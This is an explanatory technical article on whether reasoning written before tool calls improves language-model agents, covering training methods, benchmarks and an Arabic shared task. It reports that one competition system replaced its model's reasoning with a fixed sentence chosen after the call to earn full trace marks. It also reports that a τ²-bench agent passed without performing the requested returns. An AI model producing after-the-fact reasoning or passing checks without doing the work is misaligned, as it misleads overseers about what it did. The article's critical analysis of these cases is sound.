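# Reasoning before tool calls in language model agents: training it and forcing it at inference

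## What a tool call is, and how reasoning can be placed before it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot look up today's weather, move a file or refund an order. Developers therefore give the model a list of functions, or tools, and train it to write a short structured request when one of them would help. This request, called a tool call or function call, names a function and its arguments, and outside software then executes it. A language model agent makes these calls in a loop and receives the result of each before it writes the next.

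Many agents now write some reasoning before they call a tool. Developers can train a model to do this or force it at run time. Whether reasoning first helps the model pick better tools depends a good deal on which method produced the reasoning and on what one measures.

### From a request to a call

NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a documentation page, has a convenient example. A user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco and New York, and the model has one function available, `get_weather`, which takes a city and, optionally, units that default to Celsius. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, define a tool as a triple: a name, a description in plain language and a specification of the parameters. Developers usually write the triple as a schema in JSON, a common data format:

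```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "city":  {"type": "string"},
     "units": {"type": "string", "default": "celsius"}},
   "required": ["city"]}}
```

The model receives its instructions, this schema and the user's question as one long string of tokens, and continues the string. A good continuation is:

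```json
[{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "San Francisco"}},
 {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "New York"}}]
```

Markers before and after the JSON usually separate it from ordinary text. A parser finds the markers, reads the text between them and passes the function names and arguments to a program that runs them. If the model omits a bracket, the parser fails and nothing runs. Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling* describes the rest of the loop, in which the software appends each result to the conversation, runs the model again, and stops when a reply contains no call. The model can therefore also reply in plain text without calling a tool, which would have been right if the user had asked for a joke about the weather.

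The model can also write a reasoning segment before the call, between an opening and a closing think tag. It might write, "Two cities, and the function takes one city, so two calls. No units given, so leave the default." It then writes the same JSON as before. The parser ignores the reasoning and passes only the JSON to the outside program, so the reasoning can affect the action only through the tokens that come after it.

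### Why earlier tokens can change the call

Write $x$ for the prompt and $c = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$ for the tokens of the call. A model that calls straight away produces $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}).$$

If the model has first written reasoning $r$, every factor has $r$ in its condition as well:

$$P(c \mid x, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(c_t \mid x, r, c_{<t}).$$

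The model's weights are the same in both lines; only the context differs. The formula doesn't guarantee that the second probability is higher for the correct call. The words "so two calls" probably help, since they make the model more likely to continue with New York after San Francisco. But the model could equally have written "American cities, so the user wants Fahrenheit", which would make it likely to add an argument that nobody asked for. Or the two calls may have been nearly certain from the start, in which case the segment adds delay and expense without changing them. The segment may still read like an explanation of the call, which is why researchers separately study faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the call.

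There is some evidence that reasoning can harm tool calls in ordinary use. *Switchcraft* (2026) presents a small classifier that sends each tool-calling query to one of eight models. On 9,746 test queries, GPT-5.4 got 74.62% right and the cheaper GPT-5.3-chat got 75.63%. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-5.4's verbose reasoning occasionally corrupting the structured output. I would not rely on this result, because a one-point gap between two different models could have many causes.

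Mixing reasoning with actions goes back to ReAct (2022). As Lambert recounts, the model alternated between reasoning, which it used to track its plan and handle exceptions, and actions, which it used to fetch outside information. ReAct did this mainly by prompting. Toolformer (2023) instead trained a model to use tools, on examples the model bootstrapped itself. It could call a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translator and a calendar. For some years, work on prompting models to reason between actions and work on training them to call tools stayed fairly separate. Zhang and colleagues observe that most synthetic datasets for tool calling still supervise only the call and leave any reasoning to the prompt.

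### Obtaining the reasoning in training

The simplest way to train a tool-calling model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to predict example outputs. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ and target outputs $y$, SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) use only the function call as $y$ in the basic setup of *From Language to Action in Arabic*. They mask the prompt, so the model is not trained to reproduce the schemas or the user's question. In longer trajectories, developers typically mask tool outputs too, since the model does not write them.

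Trace supervision keeps this loss and changes the target. The output $y$ becomes a given piece of reasoning followed by the call, and the loss for one example splits into two terms:

$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid x) \;-\; \log P_\theta(c \mid x, r).$$

The model thus learns to reproduce, token by token, reasoning it didn't write, often from a stronger model. It learns the second term conditioned only on the dataset's reasoning, but at run time it must condition on its own reasoning, which may be worse.

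Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs. Several experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores each with a reward $r_i$, and compares every response with its own group:

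$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers the weather question eight times. Two answers contain the right calls and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

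The objective, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes it, is to maximize the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far in one step, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference model.

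$A_i$ applies to the whole response, so a reward based only on the JSON still makes the reasoning before it more probable, whether or not that reasoning contributed to the success. *OR Else* (2026) also describes a known bias in the optimization that can favor longer responses. Growth in reasoning length during GRPO training is therefore poor evidence that longer reasoning helped.

Rewards differ in how much they constrain the reasoning. Outcome-only reinforcement learning scores the final result, not the reasoning. A format reward also requires the reasoning to appear in a set form. Tool-N1, the model series of Zhang and colleagues, earns its point only if the reasoning is between think tags and the call matches the reference, but the text between the tags can be anything. A content reward scores the reasoning text itself, which requires a rule or a second model that can distinguish good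 reasoning from bad.

### Obtaining the reasoning at run time

A developer who cannot retrain the model, or does not want to, still has several options.

- An instruction in the prompt tells the model to reason before it calls. The model may not comply.
- With a prefill, the developer writes the start of the model's reply, for instance the opening think tag, and the model has to continue from there. This secures an opening but not a useful continuation.
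- A token budget limits how much reasoning the model may write. When the budget runs out, the software can close the segment and start the call.
- A thinking mode is a built-in setting that makes a model reason, or not, before it answers or acts. *ISE* (2026), for example, reports function-calling results with a switch named `enable_thinking` set to true.
- A reasoning field in the schema turns the reasoning into an argument. If `get_weather` has a text field `reason` ahead of `city`, the model fills it in first. Placed after `city`, the same field could only comment on a choice already made.

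Two other methods control the tool call. Forced tool choice is an API setting that requires the model to call some tool, or one named tool. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format or schema. In principle, either can be combined with reasoning if the format leaves room for it.

### What "better tool use" can mean

A reply to the weather question can go wrong in several ways. It may not have a valid format, in which case it can't be parsed. It may name the wrong function, such as `get_forecast` instead of `get_weather`. Tool selection accuracy, the share of cases in which the model names the right function, measures only this kind of error. The reply may also name the right function but give it the wrong arguments. When a request needs no tool, or no available tool fits it, the right behavior is abstention, which means making no call. Task completion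 is judged separately, because an agent can make six correct calls, get the seventh wrong and leave the customer without a refund.

A well-formed tool call can still have the wrong meaning. Nacar and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, their model's errors had shifted from broken structure to wrong meaning. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark, separates errors into missed calls, spurious calls and parameter errors. When three human reviewers checked its automatic judge, they confirmed every missed and spurious call in the sample but only 88% to 93% of the parameter errors, so arguments seem to be the hardest part to grade.

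Benchmark scores also depend on how many cases need a tool call. *PluginEval* has 2,500 cases that need a call and 500 that do not, so a model that always calls a tool would be right about whether to call 83% of the time. Any method that makes a model call more often will look good on a benchmark with that balance and bad on one where no tool can serve the requests.

### How BFCL scores a single call

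Most of the experiments on reasoning before tool calls report results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. For single-turn requests, BFCL checks the model's output without running the function. It parses the output into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the function name and its arguments, and compares that with a reference. According to the grading prompt in *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules, the function name must match strictly, then the arguments. The checker matches multiple calls as a set, so their order does not matter.

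According to *Switchcraft*, BFCL can reject a correct call over differences in case, punctuation or list order, and it treats every parameter in the reference as required, even if the omitted value is the default. On 2,351 single-turn items, *Switchcraft*'s more tolerant checker accepted 67 calls from GPT-5.3-chat that BFCL rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL accepted, raising the model's accuracy from 84.13% to 86.73%. Reasoning that leads the model to write "New York, NY" instead of "New York" could therefore lower its score without making the call any worse, and a two-point gain from a training method is about as large as the difference between the two checkers.

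The current version of BFCL is V4. G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a copy of the project's repository, dates V4's announcement to 17 July 2025, and papers from October 2026 still use it. It has 5,217 cases in 22 categories. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains the main groups: the benchmark's authors wrote the "non-live" prompts, users contributed the "live" ones, and multi-turn conversations run against simulated systems. V4 added web search and memory. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, these agentic tasks make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn conversations 30%, and three other groups 10% each. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) remarks that a model can be close to the ceiling on non-live calls and still fail the multi-turn categories, so it matters which score a paper reports.

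### Conversations: multi-turn BFCL and tau-bench

BFCL's multi-turn part scores the results of a model's calls. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, explain that each of its 800 items has a scripted user and one reference trajectory, which lists the calls that the item's author expected on each turn. The checker compares the state of the simulated world after the model's calls with its state after the reference calls, and also requires the model to have obtained the reference's return values. If the model fails any turn, it fails the whole item.

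In half of the items, a function or a value is missing on one turn, and the model is supposed to ask for it. The checker skips that turn, so guessing is not penalized there, but a model that asks twice fails the item because the scripted user never answers. Liu and Han paired 223 of these turns with near-identical turns on which nothing was missing, and scored each model on whether it attempted a state-changing action only when nothing was missing. Always acting and always asking both score 50% on this measure. Of seven models, gpt-5.4 came first, at 80.7%, but it ranked sixth by the official score on the same items. When they added one line telling gpt-5.4 not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its decisions about when to act did not detectably improve (+1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +4.8).

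This is a problem for research on reasoning, because a method that only makes a model more willing to act could appear to improve tool use on multi-turn BFCL, while one that makes the model more careful could lower its score.

Tau-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, replaces the script with a simulated user who responds to what the agent does. The agent plays a customer service representative with access to a database. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original release had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and compared the environment's final state with an annotated target. Any route to the right final state can pass. The benchmark also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a pass^4 of about 41%.

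A correct final state does not always prove that the agent did the task well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 runs on the 2025 successor, τ²-bench, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 9.8% of them. In one case the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The database stayed unchanged, the grading did not explicitly require a return, and the agent passed. On BFCL V4, the disagreement rate was 20.0% across 200 tasks. The audit used a single model on each benchmark, so these rates may not hold for other models.

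The current version is τ³-bench, which Barres, a lead developer, dates to 18 March 2026. Harbor's *tau3-bench* listing gives it 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking. It corrects many of the older tasks. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton benchmark page, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports that text agents with reasoning complete about 85% of tasks and text models without it about 54%. The announcement does not present this as a comparison of one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

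## An Arabic function-calling model trained and primed to reason first

AISA-AR-FunctionCall-Think, a 270-million-parameter Arabic model that Nacar and colleagues described in March 2026, combines trace supervision with a prefill. The prefill is the opening think tag, which all but forces the model to reason. In their test, the model named the right function 99.2% of the time. That is a very high score for a model of this size, but it is weak evidence that reasoning helped, because several other things changed at the same time.

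### The model before it reasoned

The starting point was FunctionGemma, a Google model with special tokens for declaring and calling tools. Google intends it as a base for further fine-tuning. On 2,873 Arabic test requests that required a call, 87% of its outputs failed to parse, and it named the right function 8% of the time.

Much of the work went into the training data, an existing set of 50,810 Arabic examples covering 36 tools. The original filter discarded valid examples that left an optional multiple-choice argument empty, so six tools had no examples left. Some tools also duplicated each other, including two for converting currency. Nacar and colleagues merged or removed tools until 27 remained.

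The prompts were also too long. A prompt that listed every tool often exceeded 4,900 tokens, but training cut each example off at 2,048, which removed the call the model was supposed to learn. The team therefore listed only five tools in each example, the right one and four others chosen at random, and the median prompt fell to about 793 tokens. This also made it easier to choose the right tool, since four random tools are often unrelated to the request.

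They then updated all the model's weights on 41,104 examples, computing the loss only on the tool call. Parse failures fell below 1% and function name accuracy rose to 65.5%. The fine-tuned model never called a tool on test requests that didn't need one. But it still sometimes called the air-quality tool when the user wanted a weather forecast, or the currency converter when the user wanted to send money.

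Reasoning that first identified what the user wanted could plausibly help with mistakes like these.

### Adding the think block

For the reasoning version, Nacar and colleagues placed a think block in front of the call in about 12,000 examples. They trained the fine-tuned model on these for three epochs, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and learns a small correction to it:

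$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension $r$, the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. Here $r$ and $\alpha$ were both 64, so the factor $\alpha/r$ is 1, and about 5.36% of the parameters were trainable. The team had tried this kind of partial adaptation on the earlier model and found it unstable at naming functions, so they used it only after full fine-tuning had taught the model to call tools.

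The loss covered both the reasoning and the tool call. The team also added requests that need no tool, to discourage the model from making unnecessary calls. With 32 examples per update, three epochs on 12,000 examples come to roughly 1,125 updates. The model had already received about 2,570 updates in the earlier round, so this was substantial further training.

AISA-Framework's *AISA-AR-FunctionCall-Think*, the model's documentation page, gives an example of the result. A user asks in Arabic what the weather is like in Riyadh today. Translated into English, and without the marker tokens, the output is:

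```
reasoning:  The user wants to know the state of the weather in the
            city of Riyadh, so the get_weather tool must be used.

call:       get_weather
              city: Riyadh
              days: 1
```

The reasoning restates the request and names the tool. It does not mention that "today" means one day, although `days` is the argument that needs the most interpretation. AISA-Framework's *AISA-AR-FunctionCall-FT*, the page for the version without reasoning, uses the same request, and that model makes the same call. Here the reasoning added tokens without changing the call, though one easy example from a documentation page is weak evidence.

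### The scores on 240 examples

Nacar and colleagues evaluated the reasoning model on a stratified subset of 240 examples. Function name accuracy was 0.992, and the hallucination rate was zero. Argument F1, which penalizes both missing and superfluous arguments, was 1.000. The model reasoned before the call in every case (a think-before-call rate of 1.000). It made a call in 99.2% of cases and correctly decided whether to call in 99.2%.

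A rate of 0.992 on 240 examples corresponds to 238 of them. The simplest explanation is that every request needed a call, and the model failed to make two calls and chose the right function for the other 238. If both rates cover all 240 examples, at most four requests needed no tool, and since the hallucination rate was zero, probably none did. The subset therefore barely tests abstention. A model that called some tool on every request would have scored at least as well on the decision to call, with a margin of at most four requests.

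The perfect argument score also seems to exclude the two missing calls, since counting them would have lowered it below 1.000.

The think-before-call rate is even less informative, because the software had already written the opening tag. The model could fail only by leaving the block empty or never making the call. A related model gives some idea of what happens without this help. Tuwaiq Academy, the Saudi institution where most of the team work, later trained another 270-million-parameter model under the same name as a baseline for a competition. *AISA-AR-FunctionCall-Think*, the academy's page for that baseline, reports that its training also used LoRA with rank 64 for three epochs, on about 10,500 examples. The page's sample code does not supply the opening tag, and only 86.8% of the baseline's outputs contained reasoning. If the official evaluation also left out the tag, priming may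 account for much of the remaining 13 points.

The baseline also casts some doubt on the perfect argument score. It named the right function in 98.2% of cases, close to the figure for the March model, but its arguments matched the reference exactly in only 54.1%. The two models had different training data and tests, so the figures do not contradict each other. Still, an F1 of 1.000 on 238 calls is weak evidence that reasoning had solved the problem of getting arguments right.

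Strict validators classified many of the reasoning model's outputs as parse failures because they began with a think tag instead of the marker that opens a function call, even if the call that followed was correct. Nacar and colleagues therefore report scores from an evaluation that permits reasoning before the call, which is reasonable for measuring what the model can do. But an application with an equally strict parser would reject the same outputs and run no tool unless the developer changed the parser to skip ahead to the call. For production use, the team recommends the version without reasoning and describes the reasoning version as exploratory.

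### Isolating the effect of the reasoning

Nacar and colleagues write that their results suggest reasoning can improve tool choice and argument extraction. The earlier model scored 65.5% and the reasoning model 99.2%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. The reasoning model succeeded in 238 of 240 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 97.0% to 99.8%.

However, the two figures come from different sets of requests. The paper gives no score for the earlier model on the same 240 examples, so some or even most of the gap could come from easier requests. It also does not include a control model trained on the same 12,000 examples with the reasoning deleted, so the improvement could come from the further 1,125 updates or from something else about the examples.

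A better experiment would start every version from the same fine-tuned model and test all of them on the same requests:

| Version | Further training on the 12,000 examples | What the software writes first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Nothing |
| Calls only | The call, with the reasoning deleted | Nothing |
| Reasoning | The reasoning, then the call | The opening think tag |
| Silenced | Same as Reasoning | An empty think block |
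| Filler | One fixed sentence, then the call | The opening think tag |

The most important comparison is between Reasoning and Calls only. Suppose Original scored 70%, Calls only 97% and Reasoning 99%. Nearly all of the improvement would come from more training on good examples, and reasoning would add two points. If Calls only instead stayed at 70%, the case for reasoning would be very strong. Reasoning and Calls only would need the same extra no-tool requests and the same number of updates.

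Silenced tests whether the model has to write the reasoning at run time. Training on reasoning traces might improve the model's choice of tool even when it doesn't write them. A developer could then train on reasoning and avoid the delay of generating it. A poor score for Silenced would be harder to interpret, because the model never saw an empty think block in training and might do badly for that reason alone.

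Replacing the reasoning with filler tests whether the reasoning's content matters, since any text before the call gives the model more computation before it chooses a function. A fixed sentence such as "I will now choose a tool" adds tokens without adding information about the request.

The test would also need more than 240 examples. Suppose the Calls only version made seven errors on them and the Reasoning version made two, both on examples that Calls only also got wrong. The versions would differ on five examples, all in favor of reasoning, yet an exact two-sided sign test would give $p = 2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. The full test set has 5,079 examples, including requests that need no tool, so using it could also show whether reasoning makes the model call tools unnecessarily.

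### A competition with points for reasoning

Tuwaiq Academy then organized a public competition on the same problem, as part of the ArabicNLP 2026 conference. In this shared task, Tuwaiq Academy's *AISA-ArabicFC* (2026), each system received a request in one of five varieties of Arabic, along with a set of candidate tools. It had to decide whether to call a tool, pick one and fill in the arguments. Track A scored only this. Track B also asked for an Arabic reasoning trace before the call. The two scores were

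$$A = 0.4\,\text{FnAcc} + 0.6\,\text{ArgEM},$$

$$B = 0.3\,\text{FnAcc} + 0.5\,\text{ArgEM} + 0.2\,\text{ThinkRate}.$$

FnAcc is the share of requests for which the system names the right function, or correctly answers that none applies. ArgEM is the share of requests needing a call for which the full set of arguments matches the reference. ThinkRate is the share of outputs with a non-empty trace. The organizers said Track B would score the consistency between reasoning and action, but no term in the formula measures it.

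The last term requires little, as the system that finished third on both tracks shows. In *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC*, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026) adapted ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter Arabic-English model, to write a short think segment and then a call in JSON. They gave the reasoning tokens less weight in the training loss and tested that choice. Their software then extracted the call and checked it against the available tools. If the model had named an unavailable function, the software changed the answer to "none". It also removed arguments not in the schema and empty or impermissible values.

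After these checks, the software threw away the model's reasoning and replaced it with a short fixed sentence in Arabic for whichever function the call named. There was a sentence for "none" as well. Every submission therefore had a trace, and the system received full marks for ThinkRate. Its Track B score on the blind test was

$$0.3(0.9938) + 0.5(0.8796) + 0.2(1.0000)$$
$$= 0.29814 + 0.43980 + 0.20000 = 0.93794.$$

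The official figure is 0.9380, and rounding in the inputs accounts for the difference. Khairallah and Zubiaga acknowledge that their Track B scores "measure trace presence, not faithfulness".

Any system would have gained the same 0.2 by putting a fixed sentence before each answer. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model and one of the organizers' comparison systems, answered without traces and scored 0.313 on Track B. The fixed sentence would have raised its score to 0.513 without changing any of its calls. A system that picked tools at random would have gone from 0.031 to 0.231.

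Among the leading systems, the trace term could only lower scores for missing traces. Tuwaiq Academy reports that 12 of the 17 systems on Track B produced a trace every time. For those systems the last term is a constant, and the other two have relative weights of 0.375 and 0.625, very close to the 0.4 and 0.6 of Track A. Their ranking on the reasoning track therefore depended almost entirely on their calls. The same three teams came first, second and third on both tracks. Ṣaqr came first on Track B with 0.9400, only 0.0020 ahead of third. Omitting the trace in one output out of a hundred would have lowered a team's score by the same 0.0020.

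The promised consistency score would not have detected the substitution either, because the software selects the fixed sentence to fit the call, so the two always agree. The sentence is useless as an explanation because it is selected after the call and could not have influenced it. To find out whether reasoning influences a call, an experimenter has to alter the reasoning before the model writes the call, as later faithfulness experiments do.

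The software deleted ALLaM's own reasoning, but that reasoning may still have helped, because it was in the model's context when the model wrote the JSON. Khairallah and Zubiaga do not compare the model with a version that goes straight to the call, so the result is not evidence either way.

### Where the remaining errors were

The competition results also make the March model's 99.2% look less remarkable. Tuwaiq Academy reports a median FnAcc of 0.9893 among the ranked systems and a best score of 0.9973. GPT-4o reached 0.927 with no examples of the task and no trace. This suggests that picking the tool was fairly easy on these requests, although GPT-4o is far larger than FunctionGemma, so its score does not show what a 270-million-parameter model can do without reasoning. The competition data contain 12,000 reasoning traces, about as many as the March model's training examples, and the two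 sets probably overlap heavily. If the 240 test examples resemble the competition data, a well-trained model would probably score near 99% with or without a think block.

Getting the arguments right was much harder than choosing the function. The best ArgEM in the competition was 0.8816 and the median was 0.8506. On the 545 development examples, Khairallah and Zubiaga's system got one function wrong but made argument errors in 54 of the 500 requests that needed a call. It matched all the arguments in 92.7% of requests in Modern Standard Arabic and 80.6% in Levantine Arabic.

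Some of this difficulty comes from conventions that a model can hardly guess. In one training example, the user asks about the weather in Doha in three days, writing "three" as a word. The reference answer keeps the city's name in Arabic script but requires the number `3.0`. In an example from Tuwaiq Academy's baseline, the user asks in Arabic to compare prices for a Samsung television in Jordan, and the model fills in `Samsung TV` and `Jordan` in English. GPT-4o had no training on these conventions and matched all the arguments only 7% of the time, though it usually chose the right function. With three worked examples in the prompt, it matched all the arguments 12.2% of the time, but its accuracy in choosing the function fell to 85.4%.

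A trace could help here if it included, for example, the fact that "three" must become a number or that a city name should stay in Arabic. But the traces in the published examples mainly cover why a tool fits the request, and most systems chose the right tool anyway.

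## Sharing the training loss between the reasoning and the call

Under trace supervision, a model learns to reproduce both the reasoning and the call. The reasoning is usually many times longer, so it supplies most of the training signal, although only the call reaches the tool. Several groups have tried to correct this by giving the call more weight in the loss. This seems to help a little, but the quality of the traces probably matters more. Many published comparisons change the traces, the examples and the weights together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

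### How much of the loss the call receives

Suppose a training example has 200 tokens of reasoning and 30 tokens of call. Ordinary SFT gives every token the same weight, so the call receives

$$\frac{30}{200+30}\approx 13\%$$

of the total weight. If each reasoning token counts for only 0.3, the call's share rises to

$$\frac{30}{0.3\times 200+30}\approx 33\%.$$

The call's share of the loss may be lower than its share of the weight. A token adds much to the loss only when the model gives it a low probability, and many tokens in a call are brackets or names copied from the schema, which are easy to predict.

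The imbalance can be even greater in real traces. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report averages of 350.74 reasoning tokens and 31.07 call tokens in *BalanceSFT*, so the call gets about 8% of the weight. They argue that ordinary SFT therefore favors plausible reasoning over precise calls.

There is a case against reducing the reasoning's weight too far. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the ice hockey schedule for February 28, 2024, and the function's default date is November 28, 2022. In its reasoning, the model works out that February is month 2, rejects the defaults and arrives at the right day, month and year. It then repeats those values in the call. The model does the hard part in the reasoning, so a lower weight on the reasoning also means a lower weight on the tokens that determine the arguments. An intermediate weight would probably work best.

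*TL-Training* (2024) gave extra weight to key tokens in the call. *Omne-R1* (2025) reduced the weight of everything inside the think tags, out of concern that long reasoning would make the call's parameters less accurate. *AgentTune* (2026) counted call tokens twice, which in the example above would give the call 23% of the loss.

With any fixed weight per token, the call's share of the loss still shrinks as the reasoning trace gets longer. At 1,000 reasoning tokens, a reasoning weight of 0.3 leaves the call only 9% of the loss. The alternative is to average the loss over each part separately and combine the two averages in a set proportion. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) does this for models that process images and text, and shifts weight from the reasoning to the answer as training proceeds. BalanceSFT also averages the loss over each part separately, but for tool calls.

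### BalanceSFT

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first circulated the method as FunReason. The later version starts from 60,000 single-turn and 30,000 multi-turn examples of function calling. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes the reasoning traces and checks that the request contains the values the call needs, that each step follows from the one before, and that the last step leads to the reference call. It also checks the function name, arguments and format. Of the 90,000 examples, 85,014 passed and 1,808 were unusable. The remaining 3,178 had acceptable requests and reasoning but failed the checks on the answer, and the team kept these as hard examples.

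The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{think}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}},$$

where each term is the average loss per token in its part. On this data, ordinary SFT corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.92. BalanceSFT starts $\alpha$ at 0.7 and treats it as a trainable parameter. From starting values between 0.5 and 0.9, it ended between 0.68 and 0.72, so the call's share rose from 8% to about 30%.

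The derivative of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{think}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}}$, so plain gradient descent would keep moving weight toward whichever part had the lower loss, and $\alpha$ would tend to drift to 0 or 1 rather than settle there. The training procedure presumably includes something that is missing from the formula.

The FunReason experiments with fixed values of $\alpha$ are easier to interpret. Accuracy on BFCL's live prompts rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.1, then fell. The value implied by ordinary SFT was higher than the best value for both a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. We would expect this pattern if the reasoning contains useful decisions but ordinary SFT gives it too much weight.

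BalanceSFT then has the current model attempt the hard examples again, writing its own reasoning. Three commercial models score the results, and responses that average at least 0.5 become new training data. The failed examples stay in the pool for another round, up to ten rounds in total.

Hao and colleagues tested the loss and the hard examples separately on BFCL V3:

| Training | Qwen 7B, single-turn | Qwen 7B, multi-turn | Llama 3B, single-turn | Llama 3B, multi-turn |
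|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 81.73 | 38.25 | 73.67 | 33.25 |
| Balanced loss | 82.20 | 41.62 | 76.82 | 34.62 |
| Hard examples | 83.85 | 43.12 | 78.28 | 35.75 |
| Both | 84.00 | 47.00 | 78.99 | 36.12 |

The first two rows differ only in the loss. All four scores improve. Qwen gains 0.5 points on single-turn requests and 3.4 on conversations, while Llama gains 3.2 and 1.4. Qwen's larger gain amounts to 27 of 800 conversations, and the table has only one score per setting. In a separate graph, the Qwen model scores 38.60 on conversations before the hard-example loop begins. This should be the same model that scores 41.62 in the table, with the balanced loss and no hard examples. If so, its two scores differ by 3.02 points, almost as much as the 3.4 points the loss appears to add.

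The hard examples helped more than the loss did in every column, but they also added data and further training, so their gains do not test the effect of the weighting.

Filtering the traces also had a large effect. In the FunReason experiments, ordinary SFT on unfiltered traces lowered the Llama model's single-turn BFCL score from 68.18 to 67.38. SFT on filtered traces raised it to 72.97, and raised Qwen's score from 78.70 to 81.94. The new loss then added about 1.7 points to each model's score, though that comparison also included extra examples that the models had generated themselves.

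On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, ordinary SFT cut the Qwen model's score from 0.87 to 0.47, while BalanceSFT left it at 0.84. Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss, but they do not report a programming score for the loss without the hard examples.

The paper's headline claim, that a 7-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-5 on BFCL, is weak evidence about the weighting. Ordinary SFT on the same data had already raised the Qwen model's score on BFCL's conversations from 3.88 to 38.25, above GPT-5's 28.50. The multi-turn training examples also cover eight kinds of system, including a file system, stock trading and vehicle controls, which appear to match the eight in those conversations.

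### Changing only the weights

Khairallah and Zubiaga, whose system came third in the Arabic shared task, ran a cleaner test with ALLaM-7B. They trained it once with a weight of 0.3 on the reasoning and once with full weight, using the same 15,583 rows and 2,596 updates. Full weight lowered exact argument match from 0.8920 (446 of 500 requests) to 0.8720 (436 of 500). The model trained with full weight made only one more error in naming the function, out of 545 requests.

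Each score comes from a single run, with the same random seed. The statistical significance of a ten-request difference depends on how many requests only one of the two models got right, which the paper does not report. If the lower weight fixed ten errors and introduced none, a two-sided sign test would give $p \approx 0.002$. If it fixed 30 and introduced 20, $p$ would be about 0.20. Neither p-value would account for variation between training runs. The result is modest evidence for down-weighting and agrees in direction with BalanceSFT.

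One can also set the reasoning's weight to zero. The model still has the given reasoning in its context during training, but it learns to predict only the calls and the final answer. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, compared this with full weight on Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. They used the same 1,000 training examples and the same settings. On 200 test tasks, the models produced a final answer this often:

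| Model | Before training, thinking on | Reasoning weight 0 | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.0% | 59.5% | 35.0% |
| 9B | 53.5% | 86.0% | 17.5% |

Training on the reasoning left both models less likely to finish tasks than before. Their individual calls were still valid, with fewer than 1% of attempts failing in each of the four trained versions. But the 9B model trained with full weight on the reasoning averaged 6.68 calls per task, compared with 4.04 when the reasoning was masked. Each task ended after eight turns, so the model may often have run out of turns before answering.

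The effect on correctness is less clear. The 9B model matched 8.25% of the reference numbers when the reasoning was masked and 6.35% when it had full weight, a difference well within the margin of error.

These models could already reason before the training, so masking let them keep their own way of reasoning. The traces were also unusual, because Ouajdi and colleagues first ran sequences of tool calls and then had a language model write the user's request and a rationale for the calls. A rationale written after every call and result is known may be a poor guide for a model that must decide what to do next. This experiment therefore doesn't show that a weight of zero is best for a model that has yet to learn to reason.

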